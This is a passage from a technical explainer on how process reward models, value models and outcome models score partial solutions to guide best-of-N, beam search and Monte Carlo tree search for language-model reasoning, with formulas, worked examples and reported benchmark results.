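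The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has 25 steps that each score 0.97, and another has five steps, four scoring 0.97 and one scoring 0.6. The products are 0.47 and 0.53, so the product favours the short solution despite its doubtful step, while the minimum favours the long one by 0.97 to 0.6. Lightman and colleagues note this bias of the product against long solutions. It hardly mattered in their tests, where selecting solutions by the product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%, a difference of three problems. It should matter even less in a beam search over steps, where competing prefixes usually have the same number of steps.

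Neither the product nor the minimum suits an evaluator trained on rollouts. Suppose its scores along a solution are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Each score estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly, and each is based on more of the text than the one before. The product is 0.32 and the minimum is 0.5, although the last estimate is 1.0. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for these models, and it did clearly better in their best-of-8 selection. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, they found that the product and the minimum did better.

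### How well an early error predicts failure

Nothing in a step-correctness label refers to the steps still to come. A step checker can still guide a search, because errors tend to lead to wrong answers. How much guidance it gives can be worked out. Let c be the probability that a prefix is free of errors, s₁ the generator's success rate from the prefix if it is sound, and s₀ its success rate if it is faulty. Then the value of the prefix is

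$$V = c\,s_1 + (1-c)\,s_0 = s_0 + c\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

A well-trained step checker estimates c, the probability that the steps so far are correct. If the generator's success rates from a sound prefix (s₁) and a faulty one (s₀) are the same for every candidate, and s₁ > s₀, ranking candidates by c also ranks them by value. The ranking matters more when the gap s₁ − s₀ is larger. Suppose the generator succeeds 70% of the time from a sound prefix and 5% from a faulty one. A candidate with c = 0.9 then has a value of 0.64, and a candidate with c = 0.3 has a value of 0.25. If the generator gets better at repairing mistakes and succeeds 50% of the time from a faulty prefix, the values become 0.68 and 0.56. Choosing the first candidate over the second then gains 12 percentage points instead of 39, even though the step checker's scores are the same.

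The other weakness is that s₁ varies. It is only 0.2 for prefix A, and zero for correct moves in the Game of 24 that make 24 unreachable. A step checker cannot distinguish two sound prefixes that differ only in how hard the remaining steps are.

### When the generator repairs its own errors

Reasoning models, which write long solutions and often review their own work, raise s₀. Yang and colleagues tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. Solutions in one set had only correct steps, while those in the other contained errors that were later fixed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. The Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 79% and 27%, and Skywork-PRM, another open model, accepted 93% and 59%.

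As with prefixes A and B, whether a low figure on the repaired set is a fault depends on whether every line has to be right or only the answer. Math-Shepherd's low figure is odd either way, because hard rollout labels ought to be lenient towards mistakes that are later repaired. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the training data and long, self-correcting solutions, which is consistent with the result.

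Their own labels allow for a solution to recover from an error. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect ("error propagation"), while a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct ("error cessation"). They had o1 apply these rules and trained a PRM on 1.7 million labels. Its F1 score on individual steps was 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best model.

The benefit for search was much smaller. With eight candidates at each step and only the best one kept, the new PRM solved 75.0% of the 500 MATH problems and the best rival 74.0%, a difference of five problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it solved five, against four. Choosing among eight finished solutions worked better than step-by-step search, solving 78.6% of the MATH problems even with a version of the PRM trained on fewer labels. A search that keeps only one prefix at each step depends heavily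 on its evaluator, and better error detection did not make up for that.

Xie and colleagues instead start from rollout labels and have a language model check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step under evaluation. If so, that success no longer counts in the step's favour. Nearly all of prefix B's successes come from repairing the slip, so its label would fall from 0.6 to about zero, while A's would stay at 0.2. Not counting these recoveries turns a value label back into something close to a correctness label.

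### Adding an estimate of success to the step score

If a step score looks only backward, an obvious remedy is to add a score that looks forward. BiRM, the model in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, has one shared network with two output layers. One output learns step correctness from labels by DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model. The other learns the chance of success from eight rollouts per step. The score of a prefix is

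$$f = g + \beta h$$

where g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the estimated probability of success, and β sets the weight of h. The form comes from A*, but the analogy is loose. In A*, both terms are distances, so their sum is an estimate of the length of the whole path, and β has no role. In BiRM, g and h are both probabilities, their sum is not a probability of anything, and the weight has to come from tuning. The two example prefixes show what that involves. With g = 1 and h = 0.2, prefix A scores 1 + 0.2β. With g = 0 and h = 0.6, prefix B scores 0.6β. B wins when β is above 2.5. For the Llama 3.1 8B generator, the experiments used β = 1.0 on MATH, 2.5 on GSM8K and 3.5 on questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. So the same evaluator would keep A on one benchmark, keep B on another, and tie on the third.

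Adding g can help because h is a noisy estimate, and whether the text so far contains an error is good evidence about the quantity h estimates. If h were exact and only the final answer mattered, h would be the whole score, and adding g could only do harm.

An experiment on PRMBench, a benchmark for models that score reasoning steps, supports this reading. A PRM was better than a value model at detecting errors in the early steps of a solution, the value model was better in the later steps, and BiRM beat both throughout. The formula above explains why the value model catches up with the PRM, but not why it overtakes it. Early on, the generator has plenty of time to recover or to fail for other reasons, so s₁ and s₀ are close and a success estimate contains little information about errors. Near the end, s₁ approaches 1 and s₀ approaches 0, so the two kinds of score converge.

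BiRM's headline gains in beam search come from one setting, Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 MATH problems with 100 candidates per step. There BiRM solved 46.1%, 3.8 points more than a PRM and 5.0 more than an ORM that learned from copied outcomes. With the two Qwen generators, BiRM's gain over the PRM on MATH was 0.7 to 1.8 points, often no larger than the spread between random seeds. BiRM also had an adjustable parameter, β, which the other two lacked.

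In the same experiment's baseline comparisons, across three generators and four search sizes, the ORM guided beam search better than the PRM in 11 of 12 cases on GSM8K, and the PRM did better in 11 of 12 on MATH. If search mainly had to anticipate the difficulty of the remaining steps, the ORM, which predicts success, should have done relatively better on the harder MATH problems, but it did worse. This fits Lightman and colleagues' point about credit assignment: outcome labels copied to every step are poor training data when most solutions fail, so a noisy estimate of the chance of success can be worse for search than a precise estimate of whether steps are correct.

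### Ranking steps, and tracking repairs

The Q-value ranking model (PQM), by Wendi Li and Yixuan Li, trains on how the Q-values of steps within one solution should rank, instead of giving each step a separate right-or-wrong target. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking it. Beam search compares steps from different solutions, so it needs more than a correct order within each. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that PQM is still built around the first error and in effect treats everything after it as invalid.

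Their alternative, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), gives a prefix one of two states. It is valid if the current reasoning has no unresolved error, and invalid otherwise. For each step the network estimates a break probability a, the chance that the step makes a valid state invalid, and a repair probability r, the chance that it makes an invalid state valid. These form a transition matrix:

$$M_t = \begin{bmatrix} 1-a_t & a_t \\ r_t & 1-r_t \end{bmatrix}$$

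The rows stand for the state before the step and the columns for the state after it, with valid first. The solution starts in the valid state, [1, 0], and multiplying by each step's matrix in turn gives the probabilities after that step. The score p is the probability of the valid state:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,r_t$$

Here is a four-step version of prefix B, with invented probabilities. The last column sets every repair probability to zero.

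| Step | Break | Repair | Score | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the count correctly | 0.05 | n/a | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2. Writes 7 × 8 = 54 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 3. Uses the 54 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| 4. Recomputes and corrects to 56 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.081 |

At step 4 the score is 0.135 × 0.95 + 0.865 × 0.80 = 0.820. Without repair, the score cannot rise, and it equals the product of each step's probability of introducing no error. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, is therefore RSP without repair.

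RSP gives credit for a repair only after the repair is written. After step 2 the score is 0.1, and a beam search with higher-scoring candidates will drop the solution there, two steps before the correction. A success predictor would score the same prefix at 0.6. The repair term keeps a search from penalizing a solution for an error it has already corrected.

RSP also learns from outcome labels, which supervise the state after the last step and, through the chain of matrices, the earlier transitions. Gan and colleagues trained it on a fifth of PRM800K plus three times as many solutions with only an outcome label, then ran beam searches with a beam of four and a small Qwen3 model as generator. With 12 continuations per prefix and a 4-billion-parameter evaluator, the search solved 79.8% of the 500 MATH problems using RSP, 74.9% using the OVM, and 61.4% using a PRM trained only on the step labels.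 On Gaokao questions, the rates were 67.9%, 63.0%, and 52.7%, respectively. With a 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator, RSP's lead over the OVM shrank to between 0.2 and 2.1 points.

Most of that advantage seems to come from training on both kinds of label. When Gan and colleagues trained RSP on outcomes alone, it averaged 69.5% over the two benchmarks with eight continuations, slightly below the OVM's 70.0% in the same setting. It averaged 59.7% with step labels alone and 72.2% with both. Removing the repair probability from the full model lowered its average by 3.3 points, so repair accounts for a smaller share of the advantage.

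The trained model also relies less on its chain than the hand-worked example suggests. Rearranging the update gives p_t = r_t + (1 − a_t − r_t) p_{t−1}, where the factor in brackets is the share of the previous score that carries over. This factor is 0.85 at step 3 and 0.15 at step 4 of the example, but its median in the trained model was 0.092. A typical step's score therefore depends mainly on a fresh evaluation of the whole prefix and only slightly on the previous score. Yet when Gan and colleagues stopped the outcome signal from reaching earlier transitions, beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Perhaps the fifth or so of steps with a carry-over above 0.2 account for most of that drop.

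### When step rewards and outcomes favour the same choice

It is possible to state exactly when following step rewards costs nothing. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, consider an agent that chooses actions one after another and compare two ways of ranking them. One is the best final outcome the agent can still expect after an action. The other is the largest discounted sum of step rewards it can still collect. Their Proposition 5.1 is that every policy that maximises the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if, at every history under consideration,

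$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{outcome}}(h)$$

Here h is the history so far, and each set contains the actions that rank highest under one of the two criteria. The rewards can differ by any amount, as long as the two rankings agree at the top.

The condition covers ties, which matter for step checkers. If five candidate steps are all correct and all score 1, all five are in the process set, so the condition fails unless they are equally good for the outcome. In the Game of 24, a perfect step checker constantly fails the condition. Wu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that allows for error. If the best action beats every worse one by at least some margin in expected outcome, step-reward values that differ from the outcome values by less than half that margin can't change the choice. For candidates with success rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is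 0.4, so each step-reward value can be off by anything less than 0.2.

The proposition assumes that the agent continues as well as possible after each action, but in beam search a fixed generator continues the prefix. The value of a prefix is therefore the generator's success rate from it rather than the best achievable outcome. To pass the corresponding test, every top-scoring candidate must also have the highest value. Prefixes A and B fail this test when a step checker scores them.

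Wu and colleagues tested the condition by training small Transformers with reinforcement learning on a task where an agent queries tools, at a penalty per query, before guessing a hidden target. The task is simple enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like that policy, while models trained on a reward for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that picks whichever query helps most immediately. The experimenters then also gave each action discounted credit for later progress. On histories chosen to distinguish the two behaviours, the condition began to hold at a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.95, and by then the trained models had switched to the optimal policy's choices. They wrote the step rewards by hand, so the experiment supports the condition but does not show how often a learned PRM would meet it.

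There is also a way to add step rewards that satisfies the condition automatically. Potential-based shaping, an older result from reinforcement learning, assigns every history a number Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted potential after a step minus the potential before it. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total from any point is

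$$R - \Phi(h)$$

where R is the final outcome reward. Since Φ(h) is the same whichever action comes next, it can't affect which one is best. Even a badly mistaken step checker would be harmless as a potential, provided that training also includes the outcome reward. A search that stops at a leaf and ranks prefixes by the checker's raw score has no such protection, because it never reaches the end of the sum where the checker's errors would cancel.

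## How best-of-N, beam search and tree search use the scores

A score affects a search only when the search uses it to decide which candidates to keep. Best-of-N does this once per problem, while beam search does it after every step, so an evaluator that suits one may not suit the other.

| Algorithm | What it scores | When the scores take effect | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished solutions | Once, at the end | All the solutions but one |
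| Greedy step selection | Candidate next steps for one prefix | After every step | All the candidates but one, for good |
| Beam search | Candidate next steps for several prefixes | After every step | Everything outside the beam, for good |
| MCTS | The new prefix at the bottom of a path | After every simulation | Nothing, while the tree stays in memory |

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses the evaluator to score only finished solutions. A finished solution has a value of 1 or 0, so predicting eventual success is the same task as judging whether the answer is right. Even if the evaluator scored unfinished prefixes at random, the result would be the same, because best-of-N never uses those scores. Only the order of the final scores matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves the choice unchanged, as Hariri and colleagues point out.

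The generator limits the accuracy of best-of-N, however good the evaluator is. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, at least one of N independent solutions is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and a perfect evaluator would reach that accuracy. This is 97% for p = 0.2 and N = 16, but only 9.5% for p = 0.001 and N = 100.

### Why scoring prefixes can pay

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A complete solution is right with probability 1/1,024. A system that checks only finished answers needs 1,024 complete solutions on average, or 10,240 steps. With a perfect step evaluator, the system can redraw each step until it is right. This takes two tries per step on average, so the whole solution takes about 20 steps.

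Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the general form of this result. Their generator picks each of D tokens from two options with equal probability, and only one string is acceptable. Finding it takes 2^D × D generator calls on average if only complete strings are checked, and 2D if the prefix is checked after every token. Their evaluator checks whether the prefix can be completed into an acceptable string. In the ten-step example, a prefix passes exactly when all its steps are correct, but in the Game of 24 a prefix can fail even if all its steps are correct.

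How much computation the step evaluator saves depends on the generator. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with two ratios that compare the generator with an ideal sampler, which produces only the generator's successful solutions. In the ten-step example, the ideal sampler is 1,024 times as likely as the generator to write a whole correct solution, but only twice as likely to write a single correct step. The computation needed to check whole solutions grows with the first ratio, while the computation needed to check steps grows with the second ratio times the number of steps, which is 2 × 10 = 20 here.

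If the generator gets 95% of steps right instead, about 60% of its ten-step solutions succeed. Generating a correct solution then takes about 17 steps when only finished answers are checked and about 10.5 when every step is checked, a saving of only about six steps. This is probably one reason search helped Yu and colleagues more in the Game of 24 than on GSM8K, where their generators were already fairly reliable.

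A real search can sample only a fixed number of candidates. Suppose a solution has ten steps and each sampled step is right with probability 1/2. With eight candidates per step and a perfect evaluator, the search has at least one right candidate at every step with probability (255/256)^10, or 96%. Best-of-8 generates the same 80 steps but would succeed only 0.8% of the time, because one of its eight solutions must be right at all ten steps.

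The calculation is sensitive to evaluator errors. If the evaluator also accepts 10% of wrong steps, an accepted step is right 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time. If it accepts 1% of wrong steps, all ten are right 90.5% of the time. Even the worse evaluator does far better than blind sampling, but its errors compound as the number of steps grows.

The 20-step figure also leaves out the evaluator's computation. Botta and colleagues show that some tasks with easily checked answers are NP-hard to solve, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method. In the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to find a subset of given numbers that adds up to a given total. A perfect evaluator of partial solutions would have to determine whether any subset can still reach the total, which is as hard as the original problem. Training a success predictor on rollouts does some of that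 computation in advance, but the predictor makes errors.

### Greedy step selection and beam search

Greedy step selection samples several next steps, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. Beam search does this for several prefixes at once and pools all their continuations before choosing. Pooling helps when a mistake lowers the score only at a later step. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a score that equals the true value of the prefix one step earlier. All the candidate next steps for a prefix then get the same score, so greedy selection picks among them at random. Beam search can still recover if the beam holds a good prefix, because one step later its continuations score higher than those of a bad prefix.

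The VGB algorithm lets the search backtrack. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree, and at each point it either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores and the generator. If a low score arrives late, the algorithm can erase the step that caused it. VGB aims to reproduce the whole distribution of successful outputs, which is harder than finding one right answer. In one example from the VGB paper, small errors in the scores badly skew the mixture of outputs over long sequences, yet every output remains acceptable.

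Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search can be suboptimal even when the values are exact. One possible cause is that a success predictor estimates how often the generator alone succeeds from a prefix, but beam search continues the prefix with the evaluator's help, which raises the chance of success more for some prefixes than for others.

Suppose prefix X needs three more risky steps, each of which the generator gets right half the time, while prefix Y needs one risky step that it gets right 20% of the time. The value of X is 0.5³ = 0.125 and the value of Y is 0.2, so a search that can keep only one prefix keeps Y. With four candidates per step and a perfect evaluator, it then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. From X it would have succeeded with probability (1 − 0.5⁴)³, or 82%. The search kept the worse prefix because the values measure how often the generator succeeds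 alone, without an evaluator selecting among candidates at each step.

### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS puts off the decision to discard. At each prefix z on the way down, the standard selection rule picks the next step a with the highest total of

$$Q(z,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(z)}{n(z,a)}}$$

Here Q(z,a) is the average score the branch has received, n(z) and n(z,a) count the visits to the prefix and to the branch, and c sets the weight on exploration. The search tries unvisited branches first.

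Suppose a prefix has 20 visits, 15 to a branch that averages 0.6 and 5 to a branch that averages 0.4, with c = 1. Their UCT totals are 1.05 and 1.17, so the search visits the weaker branch again. If the new leaf scores 0, that branch's average falls to 0.33 and its total to 1.046. The stronger branch's total is now 1.051, so it gets the next visit. A greedy search would drop the weaker branch after a single comparison. MCTS gradually reduces its share of the visits, and a few high scores from deeper prefixes would raise that share again.

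The rule above averages the scores of a prefix's continuations, but some systems pass the maximum up the tree instead. If four continuations score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.9. When the scores are exact, the maximum is closer to the prefix's true value, because the search can choose the good continuation. When they are noisy, the maximum tends to be the score of whichever continuation the evaluator overrates most. Consistent with this, the practical guide by Wei and colleagues lists maximums for code, where running tests gives a reliable verdict, and averages or sums for mathematics, where a learned model usually supplies the scores.

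The search can get the score of a new leaf in three ways:

- **Rollouts.** The share of successful rollouts has no systematic error, but it is costly and noisy. With eight rollouts, the standard error can still be as high as 0.18.
- **A learned value.** A success predictor scores the prefix directly, with no further generation. More simulations don't remove its errors, because it gives the same prefix the same score each time.
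- **Finished states only.** The search passes a score back only when a path reaches an answer. It needs no estimate for unfinished prefixes, but it learns nothing about a path until that path is complete. Some systems avoid the wait by making every node a complete solution and every branch a rewrite of it.

All three use information from the end of the solution to choose the next step, which a step checker at the leaf would not do.

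### An early AlphaZero-style system

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, using MCTS with a learned value at the leaves. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) adapted this approach to language models in a system called TS-LLM. Earlier tree searches with language models scored partial solutions by prompting a general-purpose model, and went no deeper than ten steps. TS-LLM used a trained success predictor for prefixes and a trained ORM for finished solutions, and searched trees up to 64 steps deep.

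Training the evaluator made a large difference. With a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as generator, greedy step selection solved 64.8% of Game of 24 puzzles when it used the trained evaluator and 21.0% when it used prompted GPT-3.5, a much stronger model in general. On GSM8K, it solved 52.5% with the trained evaluator and 45.8% with GPT-3.5.

Feng and colleagues then compared search algorithms with the same trained evaluator. MCTS-α runs several simulations from the current prefix, samples the next step with a preference for the most visited, and never backtracks past it. MCTS-Rollout starts every simulation from the original problem. Despite its name, it scores leaves with the learned value instead of rollouts. A third algorithm backs up scores only from finished states. A baseline without search samples complete solutions and uses the ORM to choose among them.

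| Method | GSM8K (%) | Game of 24 (%) | Chess endgames (% won) | Token-level task (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 41.4 | 12.7 | 58.1 | 0.32 |
| Greedy step selection | 52.5 | 64.8 | 67.8 | −1.30 |
| MCTS-α | 51.9 | 63.3 | 96.9 | 2.22 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 47.8 | 71.3 | 98.8 | 1.93 |
| MCTS, finished states only | not reported | 69.3 | 94.3 | 0.16 |
| Sampling with the ORM | 52.3 | 50.6 | 73.8 | 1.52 |

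How the search used the scores mattered a great deal on the long tasks. In the chess endgames, which run to 50 moves, greedy step selection won 68% and MCTS-α won 97%. In the token-level task, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 writes text for a reward model to score, and each step is a single token. Greedy selection did worse there than no search at all. MCTS can use scores from further down a branch to correct a misleading score for an early step, but greedy selection has committed to a step by then.

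The learned leaf values also helped on the token-level task. Search that backed up scores only from finished states reached a reward of 0.16 with 592 forward passes of the generator, while MCTS-α, which uses the learned values, reached 2.22 with 186. The two methods had similar results on the chess endgames.

On GSM8K, where the trees were at most eight steps deep, none of the search methods beat sampling with the ORM, which scored 52.3% using about 500 tokens per problem. Greedy step selection (485 tokens) and MCTS-α (561) scored about the same, and MCTS-Rollout scored lower while using 3,400 tokens.

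The number of candidates also limited the search. TS-LLM fixes the possible next steps when it first reaches a prefix, so it can't redraw them as the ten-step calculation assumes. Raising the maximum number of next steps from 6 to 50 improved MCTS-α from 41.6% to 74.5% in the Game of 24.

Feng and colleagues also used the search to produce training data, as AlphaZero does. Fine-tuning the generator on the correct GSM8K solutions that MCTS-α found raised its accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. With search, the new generator scored 54.1% using the old evaluators and 56.5% using retrained ones. Some gain from retraining the evaluators is expected, because value estimates are specific to the generator whose outcomes they were trained on.

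### Search depth and the horizon

MCTS-α can choose a chess move based on how the game is likely to end, even though its tree stops well before then, because the evaluator estimates the outcome from the tree's leaves. A deeper search therefore reduces errors but does not extend the planning horizon, which is already the end of the game.

Take a solution of T steps that a search builds in blocks of h steps. At each point the search generates candidate blocks, scores the extended prefixes, and keeps the best. The only reward is for a correct answer, and there is no discounting. Let V(x) be the best chance of success still reachable from prefix x, and suppose the evaluator's score V̂(x) is always within ε of it. Let b be the block the search picks and b* the block that is really best. Then

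$$V(xb) \ge \hat V(xb) - \varepsilon \ge \hat V(xb^*) - \varepsilon \ge V(xb^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The outer inequalities use the accuracy of the scores, and the middle one holds because the search picked b for its higher score. Adding the best block to x loses nothing, so each selection costs at most 2ε in the chance of success. There are T/h selections, so the total cost is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon T}{h}$$

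For T = 32 and ε = 0.02, the limit on the loss is 1.28 with one-step blocks, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The limit is 0.16 with eight-step blocks and 0.04 with a single 32-step block, which makes the search best-of-N.

Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, prove a bound of the same form for general planning problems, although their ε is the error added at each update of the value estimates. They explain that a deeper search uses fewer value estimates and relies more on its model of what each action does. For text, that model is exact, because adding a line to a prefix always gives the prefix plus that line.

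A success predictor trained on rollouts estimates the generator's success rate rather than the best reachable one, but a similar guarantee holds. Averaged over the blocks the generator might write next, its success rate is the same as it is now, so the best of several sampled blocks is at least as good on average. Each selection loses at most 2ε relative to that best block. The success rate of the whole search is therefore at most 2εT/h below that of the generator working alone, and usually well above it.

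In both versions, h sets only the number of selections. Even at h = 1, each score estimates whether the solution will end correctly, up to T steps later. If a perfect step checker scored the leaves instead, h would be the horizon, because an error more than h steps away could not affect the choice.

The bound favors long blocks, but it assumes that the best block is among the candidates, which is less likely when blocks are longer. The table uses the ten-step example again, with 16 candidates per block, so every row requires 160 generated steps.

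| Steps per block | Selections | Success with a perfect evaluator | Most that errors of ε = 0.02 can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 40 points |
| 2 | 5 | 95% | 20 points |
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 8 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% | 4 points |

Blocks should be shorter when the evaluator is better. The right length also depends on the generator, because long blocks do less harm when the generator is usually right.

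Discounting changes the weight of the leaf. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, study simulated robots that collect a reward at every step. A candidate sequence of h actions there scores

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h \hat V(s_h)$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and s_h is the situation at the end of the sequence. With γ = 0.9, the leaf's weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. A deep search of this kind depends almost entirely on the rewards within its own lookahead, and the evaluator's errors shrink by the same factor as its score. If the model of the environment and the search over actions are both perfect, their bound on the loss reduces to 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ^h). At γ = 0.99 that is 198ε for h = 1, 18.9ε for h = 10 and 3.1ε for h = 50.

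When γ is close to 1, 1 − γ^h is approximately h(1 − γ), so the bound is approximately 2ε/(h(1 − γ)). This is the undiscounted bound with T replaced by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the discount makes an endless task behave like one of about 100 steps. When a reasoning task has a single reward at the end and no discount, the leaf score keeps its full weight at every depth. The intermediate rewards are all zero, so the search ranks candidates by leaf score alone.

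### Value-Guided Search

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per problem with no clear division into steps, so the choice of block length becomes a practical question. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for these models that scores blocks of a fixed number of tokens.

The team took about 50,000 problems with checkable answers from a public mathematics collection. Four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, together wrote 14 partial solutions to each problem. The team cut each partial solution at four random places, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version completed the solution from each cut, producing 56 continuations per problem. The team then dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, about a tenth of the total, which left 2.5 million continuations for about 45,000 problems.

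Each continuation is labeled correct, incorrect, or unfinished, meaning it reached the length limit. The evaluator, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, learned to predict the label after every token of the continuation. Its value for a prefix is the probability it gives to "correct", so an unfinished solution counts as a failure. The training loss skips the tokens before the cut, which a different model may have written, so the scores estimate the success rate of the small model alone. The method takes much less compute than sampling eight rollouts from every step, since it uses only one per cut.

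The beam search extends each prefix with two candidate blocks. At a budget of 256 generations, it extends 128 prefixes and keeps the best 128 of the results. Larger budgets work better when split among several independent searches. The final answer comes from a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores. Because the evaluator runs only at the ends of blocks and solutions, it adds far less than 1% to the computation needed for generation.

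Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school competitions, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. With the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 256 generations, Value-Guided Search solved 45.7% and a plain majority vote solved 39.7%. (The paper's abstract gives the budget as 64 generations, but the results table lists 256.) A weighted vote over 256 independent solutions, using the same evaluator but no search, solved 43.2%. The final weighting therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the six-point gain, and search accounts for the other 2.5 points, or three problems.

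Two PRMs with 7 billion parameters did little better with search than with a weighted vote. The Math-Shepherd model went from 41.2% to 41.6%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from 39.8% to 40.2%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues think the gains were small because both models had learned from short solutions. This comparison can't separate the effects of the training text and the labels, but the Math-Shepherd model had also learned from rollouts, so outcome labels alone are evidently not enough to make search useful.

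A separate test compared value-guided block selection with random selection in the same search, using the evaluator for the final vote in both cases. Guided selection did better at every budget, which shows that it helped beyond the evaluator's contribution to the final vote. A mixture, in which a coin flip assigned each search tree to random or guided selection, performed roughly between the two.

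The gain depended on the vote at the end. When the search returned the single solution with the highest score, as best-of-N does, Wang, Zhou and colleagues no longer saw a benefit from searching. A likely explanation is that one overrated solution is enough to decide a best-of-N choice, whereas in a vote it has to outweigh all the solutions that agree on another answer. The solutions in a beam have also already won several comparisons by the same evaluator, so those that remain wrong are often ones it overrates. (Other experiments, with different evaluators, have found that search can do worse than best-of-N.)

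The team tried block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME. Blocks of 4,096 tokens were best at all three budgets tested, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. The trade-off in the table above predicts an optimum like this. Solutions could run to 16,384 tokens, so 4,096-token blocks allow at most four selections, while 16-token blocks allow up to 1,024. The bound 2εT/h is therefore 256 times larger for 16-token blocks than for 4,096-token blocks. At 16,384 tokens, a whole solution fits into one block, so the scores can no longer redirect any computation. A 4,096-token block is long compared with the steps in earlier step-level search, but the evaluator still predicts the outcome of the whole solution from its first block.

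The advantage over majority voting shrank with stronger generators, from 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model with 128 generations to 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model with 64. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model scored 67.0% with majority voting and 59.6% with the evaluator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the larger model's solutions may differ too much from those the evaluator learned from. The values are also estimates for a weaker model, so they can misrank prefixes for a stronger one.

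### Deciding how many candidates to generate

All of these searches sample the same number of candidates at every step. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* that much of this sampling is wasted. They ran a beam search on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and compared the continuations sampled from the same prefix. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where identical texts score 1. Prefixes with more similar continuations led to fewer distinct final answers.

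When the candidate next steps resemble one another, so do the solutions that follow from them, so sampling heavily from all of them is predictably wasteful. Uncertainty-Aware Allocation measures how much the candidates at a step differ on average. If the difference is below a threshold, the search keeps only the few candidates that the evaluator scores highest and samples fewer continuations from each. Otherwise it uses the full budget.

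This fits the analysis of evaluator errors. Near-identical steps have nearly the same value, so differences between their scores are mostly noise, and choosing among twenty of them is hardly better than choosing among three.

In beam search, the method cut token use by 10% to 42% across two generators, two kinds of score and three benchmarks. In MCTS, it cut token use by 31% to 90%. The largest reduction was with Qwen3-32B on 500 MATH problems, with the generator's own confidence guiding MCTS. Token use fell from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. When a PRM supplied the scores in the same setting, token use fell by 35% and accuracy stayed at 84%.

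Reducing computation in beam search sometimes lowered accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.2 points. Similar candidates show that the generator is consistent, but not that it is correct. If all twenty candidates make the same mistake, the method uses less computation on the step where a rare alternative would have helped most.

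## What sets the length of the horizon

If an evaluator predicts eventual success without discounting, its nominal horizon is the end of the episode, when the generator gives an answer or reaches a limit. A success counts the same however many steps away it is.

Suppose a search can keep only one of two prefixes. The generator reaches the right answer from the first 90% of the time and needs 30 more steps. It reaches the right answer from the second 60% of the time and needs 5 more steps. An undiscounted success predictor scores them 0.9 and 0.6, so the search keeps the first, even though finishing it takes about six times as much text.

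A different evaluator could reverse that choice at the same search depth, depending on which policy is assumed to finish the solution when the labels are made, where the episode ends, and whether the score shrinks with distance.

### The policy that finishes the solution

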